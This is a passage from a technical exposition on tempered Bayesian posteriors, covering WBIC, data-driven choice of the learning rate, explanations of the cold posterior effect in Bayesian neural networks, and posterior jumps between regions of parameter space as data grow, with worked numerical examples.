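In a regular model that contains the truth, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are both $d/2$, so the error is $d/2n$ to leading order at every fixed $\beta$. In other models, temperature affects the leading term. The derivative of the bracket at $\beta = 1$ is $\nu(1)-\lambda$, because the terms in $\nu'$ cancel. Slight cooling therefore reduces the error when $\nu(1)$ is below $\lambda$, and slight warming reduces it when $\nu(1)$ is above $\lambda$.

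The singular model with mean $a^2+b^2$ and true mean zero, for which $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\nu(1) = 0.20$, is a case where cooling helps. Integrating numerically at other temperatures gives:

| $\beta$ | $\nu(\beta)$ | $n$ × Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.224 | 0.29 |
| ∞ | 0.250 | 0.25 |

Bayes' rule is still optimal on average over true parameters drawn from the prior, but the prior gives probability zero to a mean of exactly zero. If the true mean is positive, the model behaves like a regular one and the advantage of cooling disappears for large $n$. Cooling does not help in every singular model, because maximum likelihood can overfit severely near a singularity. For most singular models, $\nu(\beta)$ is unknown.

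McLatchie and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the posterior concentrates, the predictions at all $\beta$ in a fixed range approach those of the maximum-likelihood parameter, even if the model is wrong. In simulations with a Gaussian model, they found that accuracy was almost flat in $\beta$ above a threshold that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. They conclude that choosing $\beta$ for predictive accuracy is an ill-defined problem in moderate to large samples. The choice can still matter in small samples. For example, after a short run of tosses that are all tails, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is zero.

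The theorem leaves out values of $\beta$ as small as $1/n$, and a wrong model can benefit from exactly those. In the Gaussian example with data variance 4 and a flat prior, the posterior variance is $1/(n\beta)$ and the predictive variance is $1+1/(n\beta)$. The predictive variance matches the data at $\beta \approx 1/(3n)$. The loss per example then falls from about 2.00 to 1.19, leaving out a constant, whereas any fixed $\beta$ stays near 2.00 for large $n$. But this posterior has a variance of about 3, however many examples there are, and says almost nothing about the mean. Other goals lead to other temperatures:

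| Goal in the Gaussian example | Best $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Posterior spread equals the sampling error of the mean, $4/n$ | $1/4$ |
| Bayes prediction with low log loss | about $1/(3n)$ |
| Low log loss from a single posterior draw | as large as possible |

SafeBayes, which searches over values of $\beta$ up to 1, would select $\beta = 1$ here. The posterior already concentrates on the right mean, so there is no mixing to suppress.

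### Thermodynamic integration and WBIC

Physicists often compute free energies by simulating a system at several temperatures, and the same method gives the marginal likelihood. The derivative of $-\log Z(\beta)$ is the mean energy $U(\beta)$, and $-\log Z(0) = 0$ because the prior integrates to 1. Therefore

$$-\log Z(1) = \int_0^1 U(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

This is thermodynamic integration. In a singular model with many examples, $U$ exceeds its base $nL_n(w_0)$ by about $\lambda/\beta$ once $\beta$ is well above $1/n$. Integrating $\lambda/\beta$ from $1/n$ to 1 gives the familiar penalty, $\lambda\log n$. Each tenfold range of $\beta$ contributes about $2.3\,\lambda$, so the simulation temperatures should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

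Watanabe found that the mean energy $U$ at a single temperature can give the free energy at $\beta = 1$. This free energy is the integral of $U$ over $\beta$ from 0 to 1, which is also the average of $U$ over that interval. The derivative of $U$ is minus the variance of the energy, so $U$ falls strictly as $\beta$ rises unless the training loss is constant. A continuous, strictly falling function equals its average at exactly one point, so $U$ equals the free energy at exactly one value $\beta^*$.

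Setting $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda/\beta^*$ equal to $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n$ gives $\beta^* \approx 1/\log n$ for any $\lambda$. Watanabe proves that $\beta^*\log n$ converges to 1 in probability and defines WBIC, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, as the mean energy at $\beta = 1/\log n$. At this temperature, $T = \log n$, the thermal energy $\lambda T$ equals the penalty $\lambda\log n$.

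The pattern holds even for ten coin tosses. If seven are heads, $U$ falls from 10 at $\beta = 0$ to 6.55 at $\beta = 1$, and it equals the free energy, 7.19, at $\beta^* = 0.33$. Approximating $\beta^*$ by $1/\log 10 = 0.43$ gives a WBIC of 6.99.

WBIC also has a random error of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ in some singular models. For the small network with $K = (ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$ and a million examples, the penalty $\lambda\log n$ is 10.4 and the leading random term has a standard deviation of at most 2.3. In regular models this term vanishes.

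Two temperatures of order $\log n$ give an estimate of the learning coefficient itself:

$$\frac{U(\beta_1)-U(\beta_2)}{1/\beta_1-1/\beta_2} \to \lambda.$$

The unknown base energy cancels, and the ratio is a heat capacity measured over a finite change in temperature.

### Choosing β from data

WBIC uses a fixed temperature to compute a quantity defined at $\beta = 1$. Choosing $\beta$ for the posterior used in inference is harder, because methods with different goals can give different values. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes two methods that calibrate the posterior's spread. Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's information to that of a bootstrap posterior, and Syring and Martin adjust $\beta$ until credible intervals cover the target at the stated rate. In the Gaussian example, both methods lead to $\beta = 1/4$.

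Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, put a prior on $\beta$ and update it with held-out data. They use the joint probability of all held-out points when the goal is to cover the best parameter, and the product of the points' separate predictive probabilities when the goal is prediction. A posterior predictive check, which compares the data with simulated data, may not help to choose $\beta$. For the Gaussian linear model with known variance, *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that the check's p-value is the same at every $\beta$.

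Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared five methods on simulated regressions with up to 5,000 examples. In one setting they omitted a relevant input, which doubled the noise variance the model should have assumed. Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation then chose a $\beta$ that fell as $n^{-1.04}$, with a 95% interval for the exponent from $-1.05$ to $-1.03$. This rate is close to the $1/n$ in the Gaussian example, and the same widening of the predictions explains it. When the model was correct, the method chose an effectively infinite $\beta$ in about half the data sets, and in the rest $\beta$ fell as $n^{-0.63}$. The $\beta$ chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant in both settings.

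Ray and colleagues also prove how small $\beta$ can be in a regular model before standard theory fails. The posterior approaches a Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate only if $\beta$ is much larger than $1/n$. The posterior mean matches that estimate, up to errors smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, only if $\beta$ is much larger than $1/\sqrt n$. On US wage data, unlike in the simulations, Bayesian cross-validation always selected an effectively infinite $\beta$.

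Sampling a neural network's posterior at every candidate temperature takes a lot of compute. Ng and colleagues avoid this by treating $\beta$ as a parameter of the model. They normalize $p(y|x,w)^\beta$ over $y$, which in regression divides the assumed noise variance by $\beta$. They then maximize the resulting likelihood over both $w$ and $\beta$ by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), stopping when the likelihood on validation data no longer improves. Finally, they sample a posterior only once, with both the prior and the likelihood raised to the power of the fitted $\beta$.

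They compared this with a search over nine values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1,000. The regression rows give squared error in thousandths (lower is better) and the image rows give accuracy in percent.

| Data | Plain SGD | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta$ by likelihood | $\beta$ by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 106 | 75 | 82 | 76 |
| Energy | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Naval | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
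| MNIST | 99.05 | 99.28 | 99.38 | 99.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented images | 91.9 | 88.4 | 92.8 | 92.8 |

The method was about four times faster than the search on the regression tasks and eight times faster on the image tasks. Its theoretical support covers only predictions that average the rescaled model in Gaussian linear regression. In the image experiments, however, the chosen $\beta$ suited predictions that average the original model. The gap between $\beta = 1$ and the chosen temperature is largest in the last row, at 4.4 percentage points. On those data, ordinary Bayesian averaging does worse than a single network trained by SGD.

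## Why cold posteriors predict better in some neural networks

On augmented CIFAR-10 images, Ng and colleagues had to lower the posterior's temperature before it predicted better than SGD. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues had described this pattern four years earlier in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) and named it the cold posterior effect. It puzzled Bayesians because Bayes' rule fixes the temperature at 1, but the temperatures that worked best were often a tenth of that or less.

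### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues sampled network weights with Langevin dynamics, which treats the weights as particles that slide downhill on an energy surface while friction slows them and random kicks heat them. The strength of the kicks sets the temperature. The energy includes both the negative log prior and the negative log-likelihood, so these are cold posteriors in the strict sense. To save computation, they estimated the slope from small batches of data. They also shrank the step size over repeated cycles, keeping one network at the end of each.

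The experiments used two networks, each with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on every weight. ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the sampler produced an ensemble of 27 networks. The other, which combined convolutional and recurrent layers, trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

On the images, the ensemble at $T = 1$ predicted worse than a single SGD network, which was 92.2% accurate. Accuracy and cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the correct label on test data) both improved markedly below $T = 0.1$. Even at $T = 10^{-4}$, which amounts to counting every image 10,000 times, the ensemble beat the SGD network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

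If the true network is a draw from the prior and the likelihood is right, the posterior at $T = 1$ gives predictions with the lowest possible expected log loss. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on small networks with artificial data generated that way, and $T = 1$ did predict best. So when cooling helps on real data, they suspect the prior, the likelihood or the sampler. They also found that other researchers had been cooling their posteriors for years, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

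### A more accurate sampler

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC also moves the weights like particles, but it computes every slope from the full training set and accepts or rejects each proposed move, which corrects for the error of moving in finite steps. On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and the whole run, on 512 processors, needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

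At $T = 1$, the resulting ensembles had better accuracy and log-likelihood than either SGD or ensembles of separately trained networks, on both the images and the reviews. On the reviews, Izmailov and colleagues also ran HMC at six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, and $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood.

For CIFAR-10 they instead reran Wenzel and colleagues' own sampler at two temperatures, with and without data augmentation, which here means randomly flipping and shifting the training images while keeping their labels. They also tried both batch normalization and filter response normalization for the signals inside the network. Batch normalization complicates the likelihood because it makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. Filter response normalization avoids this dependence.

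| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helps in both rows with augmentation and hurts in both rows without it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely an artifact of augmentation. The results of Ng and colleagues are consistent with this, since cooling raised accuracy far more on augmented images than on the originals. But turning augmentation off is a poor remedy, because the best result in the table requires both augmentation and cooling. Augmentation adds about one point of accuracy or less at $T = 1$, but six to nine points at $T = 0.1$.

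Wenzel and colleagues had already run a ResNet without augmentation or batch normalization. They call the experiment slightly inconclusive but say that the cold posterior effect remains. Izmailov and colleagues read the same plot as showing that the posterior performs near its best at $T = 1$.

Augmentation cannot explain the original result on film reviews, because that experiment didn't use any. The sampler's settings are a likelier cause. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and obtained an accuracy of 85.5% and a cross-entropy of 0.35 at $T = 1$, while Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81% and 0.45.

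### What augmentation does to the likelihood

Suppose each training step uses one of $K$ altered copies of an image, chosen at random. On average, the sampler then works with the energy

$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \log p(y\,|\,x^{(k)},w),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th copy and $y$ its label. Each copy's likelihood therefore enters with power $1/K$. Take ten copies and two networks, one of which gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every copy and the other 0.5. Ten independent examples would favour the first network by a factor of $1.98^{10}$, or about 930. The averaged energy favours it by only 1.98.

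Setting $T = 1/10$ would restore the full factor. That is probably too large a correction, because ten versions of one photograph contain less information than ten photographs. A reasonable power is therefore somewhere between 1 and 10. One of the earlier papers that Wenzel and colleagues list used $T = 1/5$ for roughly this reason.

*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) describes the problem as one of label noise. A likelihood raised to a small power barely penalizes a network for being unsure of a label, as if the labels were unreliable. Cooling corrects this, and so does a likelihood that models label noise explicitly. With one such likelihood, the noisy Dirichlet model, the paper finds no cold posterior effect even with data augmentation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and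 colleagues, 2026) also cites Nabarro and colleagues (2022) and Bachmann and colleagues (2022) for explanations based on augmentation.

### Labels that are cleaner than the model expects

The likelihood may understate the evidence in each label even without augmentation. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that including a wrong image was worse than leaving out a right one, and one of the data set's creators then checked every label. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) models this curation by assuming that $S$ people label each image independently and that the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If a network assigns probability $p$ to a label, the probability that all $S$ people choose it is $p^S$, which is the likelihood of a tempered posterior with $\beta = S$.

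Suppose three people label each picture as a cat or a dog. For one picture, network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and network B gives it 0.6. A single "cat" label favours A by a factor of 1.5, and three matching labels favour it by $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$. After ten such pictures, the factor is about 58 with one label per picture and about 190,000 with three. The first is the factor under the ordinary likelihood, and the second is the factor under $\beta = 3$.

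Part of this evidence comes from the picture being in the data set at all. The three people agree with probability 0.73 according to A and only 0.28 according to B, so a picture on which they disagree favours B by a factor of $0.72/0.27 \approx 2.7$. But the curators discarded those pictures, and a cold posterior doesn't account for them. If B is right about a large pool of such pictures, the ones that survive curation barely favour either network, and nearly all the evidence for B is in the discarded ones. Aitchison therefore doesn't expect the best temperature to equal $1/S$ exactly. In simulations with artificial data, the best temperature fell roughly in proportion to $1/S$.

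Aitchison ran a test on real data from Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer classifications each. One data set contained 12,500 random images, and the other contained the 12,500 images on which volunteers agreed most. As the temperature fell, test error and log loss changed by a factor of about 3 on the curated images but by only about 20% on the random ones. Curation therefore strengthens the cold posterior effect, but some of the effect remains without it.

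Two further experiments are harder to interpret because their results fit several explanations. Aitchison trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. The effect was strong with one label per image and almost disappeared with all 50. But 50 labels that mostly agree raise the likelihood to roughly the 50th power, so the posterior at $T = 1$ was about as concentrated as one with $\beta = 50$ and one label per image. Any explanation in which the ordinary likelihood is too weak predicts the same outcome. In the other experiment, adding random errors to the labels removed the effect and eventually reversed it.

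*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) objects that real curators tolerate some disagreement and so discard fewer difficult images than Aitchison's model assumes. Curation should therefore have a weaker effect in practice. The rerun on CIFAR-10 is a stronger objection, because cooling helped only with augmentation even though the images were equally curated in all four rows of the table.

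In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020), Adlam, Snoek and Smith make an argument that doesn't depend on how people collected the labels. Common priors for Bayesian networks imply that a second person would often label the same image differently, which is implausible for clear photographs or handwritten digits. They illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, which networks with random weights approach as they become very wide. In one two-class example, the chance that two labels of the same input differ is 2% at $T = 1$ and about 0.4% at $T = 0.01$. Cooling improved accuracy and log-likelihood when they used a Gaussian process to classify CIFAR-10.

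In Gaussian process regression, lowering the temperature $T$ leaves the predicted mean unchanged and multiplies the predictive variance by $T$. The temperature with the lowest log loss is therefore the average of $e^2/\sigma^2$ over test points, where $e$ is the prediction error and $\sigma^2$ is the predictive variance at $T=1$. This temperature is below 1 when the predicted errors are larger than the actual ones. Adlam and colleagues generated data with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The best temperature was below 1 when they fitted the data assuming a standard deviation of 1, equal to 1 when they assumed 0.1, and above 1 when they assumed 0.01.

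### A poor prior

Researchers usually choose a Gaussian prior on the weights for convenience, but it can give high probability to implausible functions. When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 weights from their prior, a typical network assigned almost all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units, which they take as a sign that the prior does more harm in larger networks.

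The HMC results weaken this explanation. At $T = 1$, HMC beat SGD on the reviews and on CIFAR-10 with every Gaussian prior variance that Izmailov and colleagues tried. The shape of the prior also mattered little. On the reviews, accuracy was 86.9% with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails, and 86.6% with a Gaussian. Strange individual draws from the prior evidently do not prevent good predictions once there are tens of thousands of examples.

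Priors may matter more in reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with little data and collects the rest itself. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studied deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the total future reward of each action. The experiments used no data augmentation, and the settings were tuned at $T = 1$ on one of four simple video games. Lower temperatures still gave higher scores, including on the game used for tuning. The lowest setting, $T = 0$, reduces the posterior to its most probable weights.

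They found that trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were closer to a Laplace distribution, and that agents with a Laplace prior performed better. They also cite Fortuin and colleagues, who reduced the cold posterior effect in supervised learning by improving the prior. But the likelihood was wrong too, since it assumed Gaussian prediction errors and statistical tests often rejected that assumption. An agent's score also depends on how well it explores, so this experiment doesn't isolate the quality of its predictions.

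### Underfitting and approximate posteriors

At $T = 1$ a single posterior draw fits the training data worse than an SGD network does. We would expect this from the law $U = E_0 + \lambda T$, because most draws at positive temperature have energy above the minimum. Averaging many draws can compensate for this worse fit. In one set of ten HMC samples on CIFAR-10, the individual networks had an average cross-entropy of 0.80, and their ensemble had a cross-entropy of 0.38.

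Averaging networks sampled at $T = 1$ can still leave them less accurate than an SGD network when the test data differ from the training data. On MNIST digits with strong added noise, Izmailov and colleagues found that a single HMC network at $T = 1$ was about 20% accurate and an SGD network nearly 60%. Averaging did not close the gap, but lowering the temperature to $10^{-3}$ did. Cooling can therefore help on corrupted inputs even when it brings no improvement on ordinary ones.

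According to Odgers and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that cooling corrects underconfident predictions. Odgers and colleagues agree and trace one source of the excess uncertainty to mean-field variational inference. This method replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually Gaussian, in which all weights are independent. Because approximations that take little compute are common, the cold posterior effect can appear with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no data augmentation.

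Suppose the linear model $y = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ has noise of variance 1 and a standard Gaussian prior on each weight, and all ten training inputs are at $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. The data determine $\theta_1+\theta_2$ well but give no information about $\theta_1-\theta_2$. At the input $(1,1)$, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is $2/21$, or about 0.095. The best approximation that treats the weights as independent gives each a variance of $1/11$, so the variance of the prediction is $2/11$, nearly twice as large.

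A cold posterior leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the approximate variance by $T$, so $T = 11/21 \approx 0.52$ restores the exact value. With 100 weights instead of two, and inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or all $-1$, the same calculation gives $T \approx 0.011$. Away from the data, the approximation understates the variance. At $(1,-1)$ it gives 0.18 while the exact variance is 2, so correcting it would require raising the temperature above 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with equal prior variances, the approximate predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact average.

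In wide networks, the mean-field approximation can get even the predicted mean wrong. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, analyse a linear network with one hidden layer of $M$ units and a fixed data set. Without tempering, the approximation stops depending on the data once $M$ is large enough, and its predictions return to those of the prior. They then raise only the likelihood to the power $1/T$ and let $T$ shrink as $M$ grows. The predicted mean starts to respond to the data when $T$ is of order $1/\sqrt M$, but the variance responds only when $T$ is of order $1/M$. By then the mean is already the least-squares fit, with no influence from the prior. No schedule in which $T$ is a constant times a power of $M$ recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior.

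These results cannot explain a cold posterior effect in networks whose weights come from a sampler. Wenzel and colleagues found that each component of the particles' momentum in their simulation had an average energy of $T/2$, as equipartition predicts. Their sampler also agreed with HMC on small networks, and $T < 1$ remained best on both tasks at every batch size they tried. However, a sampler that equilibrates within one region of weight space and never leaves it could also pass the momentum check.

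Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, compared samplers on CIFAR-10, starting them from the HMC networks that Izmailov and colleagues published. Their method writes each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which lets the sampler take larger effective steps. The table gives results for ten samples from each method, with distances relative to the size of the weights.

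| Sampler | Distance between successive samples | Cross-entropy, single network | Cross-entropy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 1.37 | 0.800 | 0.381 |
| Ordinary small-batch sampler | 0.26 | 0.690 | 0.464 |
| Kim and colleagues' sampler | 1.37 | 0.739 | 0.353 |

The ordinary sampler's ensemble is worse than HMC's by 0.08, about the difference a tenfold change in temperature makes in the rerun on CIFAR-10. Sampling error is therefore large enough to matter, but its direction is less clear. Izmailov and colleagues expect batch noise and finite steps to spread the samples too widely, which cooling would correct. However, Kim and colleagues' ordinary sampler produced networks that were individually better but too similar to one another, as if the posterior were already too cold.

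### What large-sample theory can explain

McLatchie and colleagues proved that temperature stops mattering for prediction once the posterior has concentrated. They suggest that their simulated accuracy curves show the cold posterior effect in a simpler setting, but the curves only partly resemble it. In their Gaussian example, the curve is flat below a threshold temperature that rises with the amount of data. With enough data, $T = 1$ is already on the flat part, whereas Wenzel and colleagues found large gains from cooling below $T = 1$. McLatchie and colleagues also acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions.

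Watanabe's formula for the Bayes error is more specific. For a fixed model with many examples, cooling from 1 to $T$ reduces the expected loss by

$$\frac{(1-T)(\lambda-\nu)}{n},$$

where $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation at the lower temperature. Outside regular models that contain the truth, where it vanishes, this gain is of order $1/n$, but that is not necessarily small when $\lambda$ is in the thousands. With 50,000 images, the gain of 0.094 in the first row of the CIFAR-10 temperature table would require $\lambda - \nu$ to be about 5,200. The learning capacities that Chen and colleagues measured for two other networks on CIFAR-10 are close to that, so the size of the effect does not rule out this explanation.

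There are better reasons to doubt it. With augmentation, the energy is no longer a sum of log-likelihoods of independent examples, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. Without augmentation, cooling raised the loss by 0.079 in the batch-normalized network, and $\nu$ would have to exceed $\lambda$ by about 4,400 for the formula to produce that increase.

The HMC samples also suggest that these networks are far from the large-sample limit. The formula relies on posterior draws nearly agreeing in their predictions, but for some test images the probability of the correct label was close to 1 in some samples and close to 0 in others. Most weights also varied about as much under the posterior as under the prior, though this is weak evidence on its own, because many weights in a singular model can vary without changing the function.

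A wrong likelihood or prior also does not by itself produce a lasting effect. In a wrong model $\nu$ can be far from $\lambda$, but if the posterior concentrates on one set of predictions, the benefit of any fixed temperature still fades as $n$ grows. It may fade more slowly than $1/n$ in singular models that violate Watanabe's finite-variance condition. A large gain from cooling therefore suggests that the posterior has not yet concentrated, even if the model is also wrong.

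The formula also predicts that, once $n$ is large, doubling the training set should halve the gain from cooling. Wenzel and colleagues ran a related experiment comparing sampling at $T = 1$ with SGD on the same energy, which approximates the limit $T = 0$ with a single network. On the film reviews, having few examples hurt sampling at $T = 1$ more than it hurt SGD, as one would expect if cooling helps less as data grows. On CIFAR-10, however, sampling at $T = 1$ had the lower cross-entropy with few images, and SGD overtook it as the training set grew.

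## How the posterior jumps between solutions as data accumulate

Watanabe's large-sample formulas describe a posterior that has already gathered around the best parameters. With fewer examples, most of the probability can lie around a less accurate solution, if more of the parameters around that solution are nearly as good as it is. As examples accumulate, the probability moves to a more accurate solution, sometimes over a narrow range of sample sizes. Watanabe expects such jumps in deep learning, because even a huge training set is far from the large-sample limit for a deep network.

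### A free energy for each region

Split the prior into $K$ pieces, $\varphi = \varphi_1 + \dots + \varphi_K$, each concentrated on one region of parameter space. The partition function is an integral over the prior, so it splits in the same way:

$$Z = \sum_{k=1}^K Z_k, \qquad Z_k = \int \varphi_k(w)\,e^{-\beta H(w)}\,dw.$$

Each region has a local free energy $F_k = -\frac1\beta\log Z_k$, and its posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-\beta F_k}$. The sum of the $Z_k$ is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times as large. Taking logarithms gives

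$$\min_k F_k - \frac{\log K}{\beta} \;\le\; F \;\le\; \min_k F_k.$$

With ten regions and $\beta = 1$, the total free energy is therefore within 2.3 of the lowest local one, however large $n$ is.

Watanabe's theorem applies to each region separately, provided that the finite-variance condition holds there. If $w_k$ is the best parameter in region $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the learning coefficient around it, then up to smaller terms

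$$F \approx \min_k\left\{nL_n(w_k) + \frac{\lambda_k}{\beta}\log n\right\}.$$

The loss term grows faster with $n$ than the penalty, so with enough data the region with the lowest loss always ends up with nearly all the posterior probability. But when $n$ is small, a region with a higher loss can have the lower free energy if its learning coefficient is small enough.

Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor*, illustrates this with a single parameter and the loss $K = (w+1)^2(w-1)^4$. Both $w=-1$ and $w=1$ reproduce the truth, but the loss is quadratic around the first ($\lambda = 1/2$) and quartic around the second ($\lambda = 1/4$). Because the two losses are equal, the posterior odds in favour of the flatter minimum, $w=1$, grow only as $n^{1/4}$. With a uniform prior, they are about 9 to 1 at 100 examples and 29 to 1 at 10,000. Carroll then raises the flatter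 minimum slightly, so it no longer reproduces the truth, and integrates over each region numerically. The flatter minimum has the lower free energy until about $n = 17$, after which the more accurate one does.

### A worked crossing

Suppose a model has a simple region A and a complex region B. The best loss in B is lower by 0.01 nats per example (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural), and its learning coefficient is higher by 5. If we ignore the smaller terms and replace $L_n$ by its average $L$, the two free energies at $\beta = 1$ are equal when

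$$0.01\,n = 5\log n,$$

which gives $n \approx 4{,}170$. (The equation has another solution just above $n = 1$, where the large-sample formula means nothing.)

| Examples | B's advantage in loss, $0.01\,n$ | B's extra penalty, $5\log n$ | Posterior probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | $2\times10^{-11}$ |
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 19% |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 95% |
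| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 99.9% |

As the sample grows from 3,920 to 4,420 examples, the odds go from 9 to 1 in favour of A to 9 to 1 in favour of B. Tokuda, Nagata and Okada compare transition points of this kind to the temperature at which ice melts, and connect them to the smallest sample that reveals the structure of a density.

Raising the temperature delays the crossing. At $\beta = 1/2$ the penalties double, and the formula gives a crossing near 9,120, which is somewhat too high. With averaged losses only the product $n\beta$ matters, so halving $\beta$ must exactly double the crossing point, to about 8,340. The error arises because the penalty is really $(\lambda/\beta)\log(n\beta)$, and the large-sample expansion drops the part that doesn't depend on $n$.

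Other constants matter just as much. If B also has 1/148 of A's prior weight, its free energy rises by 5 nats, and the crossing moves from 4,170 to about 4,730. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study Bayesian inference over slightly noisy computer programs, where a simple but wrong program can have more posterior probability than a correct one until there are enough data. They expect lower-order terms to be significant there and treat the learning coefficient as a starting point.

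The randomness of the data has an even larger effect. Suppose B's best parameter reproduces the true distribution and A's predictions are close to it. The log-likelihood ratio between the two then has a variance of about 0.02 per example, twice its mean. Over 4,170 examples, its sum has a standard deviation of 9.1 nats, enough to move the crossing by about 1,000 examples in either direction. Within one data set, the log odds follow a random walk with drift, so they can cross zero several times. Averaged over many data sets, the change would be much more gradual than it is in the table.

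### Which region predicts better

Watanabe points out that the region with the lowest free energy may not predict best, and the same is true of whole models. If we restrict the posterior to region $k$ at $\beta = 1$, the expected loss on a new example is about $L(w_k) + \lambda_k/n$. In the worked example, B therefore predicts better once $5/n$ falls below 0.01, which happens after 500 examples. Between 500 and 4,170 examples, most of the posterior is in the region that predicts worse. At 2,000 examples, the expected loss in that region is 0.0075 nats per prediction higher than in B.

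The delay arises because the free energy at $\beta = 1$ is the sum of the losses from predicting each example in turn. B predicts worse at first, and by 500 examples its total is 26 nats higher than A's. From then on B predicts better, but it needs another 3,670 examples to make up the difference.

### Latent heat and coexistence

Water freezes by a first-order transition. At the freezing point, ice and liquid water have the same free energy, but ice has less energy and less entropy. Water must therefore release a fixed amount of energy, its latent heat, to freeze.

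Regions A and B are related in a similar way. At the crossing, B's best total loss is lower than A's by $0.01 \times 4{,}170$, or about 42 nats. But B also has a higher heat capacity, so its thermal energy $\lambda T$ is higher by 5. The mean energy $U$ therefore drops by about 37 nats as the posterior moves from A to B. The entropy drops by the same amount, because the free energies are equal and $T = 1$. If we count $1/n$ as the temperature, adding data cools the posterior until it freezes into a smaller and more accurate region. (This calculation uses averaged losses. With real data, fitting noise also lowers the energy in each region by $\nu$. If $\nu$ is close to $\lambda$ in both regions, the drop in energy returns to about 42 nats.)

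The two regions also coexist near the crossing, in the sense that a posterior draw has a substantial chance of coming from either one. Each draw is entirely in one region, whereas ice water contains both phases at once in different places. If the loss is high everywhere between the regions, a sampler that starts in A may stay there long after B has become more probable, much as pure water can remain liquid below its freezing point.

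### Why the jump is a crossover

A strict phase transition requires the free energy or one of its derivatives to be singular, and a fixed model with finite data has no such singularity. Under Watanabe's assumptions, $Z(\beta)$ integrates the Boltzmann weight of a smooth, bounded energy over a bounded region. It is therefore positive and analytic at every $\beta > 0$, so its logarithm is analytic too. The lower of the two curves $F_A$ and $F_B$ has a kink where they cross, but the exact free energy is smooth there and lies $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ below the kink.

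Water in a glass also freezes with a slightly rounded transition because it has finitely many molecules, but there are so many that nobody could measure the rounding. Physicists obtain an exact singularity by letting the number of molecules go to infinity at a fixed temperature. Letting $n$ go to infinity in a fixed model does not sharpen the crossing, which stays at 4,170 examples while the posterior moves further past it.

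The jump becomes sharper only along a sequence of different problems. Write $\Delta\lambda$ for the gap in the learning coefficient and $n_c$ for the crossing point. The odds then change from 9 to 1 to 1 to 9 over a fraction of about

$$\frac{2\log 9}{\Delta\lambda\,(\log n_c - 1)}$$

of $n_c$. The table compares the worked example with two others. The last column gives the standard deviation of the crossing point between data sets, again assuming that B reproduces the truth and A's predictions are close to it.

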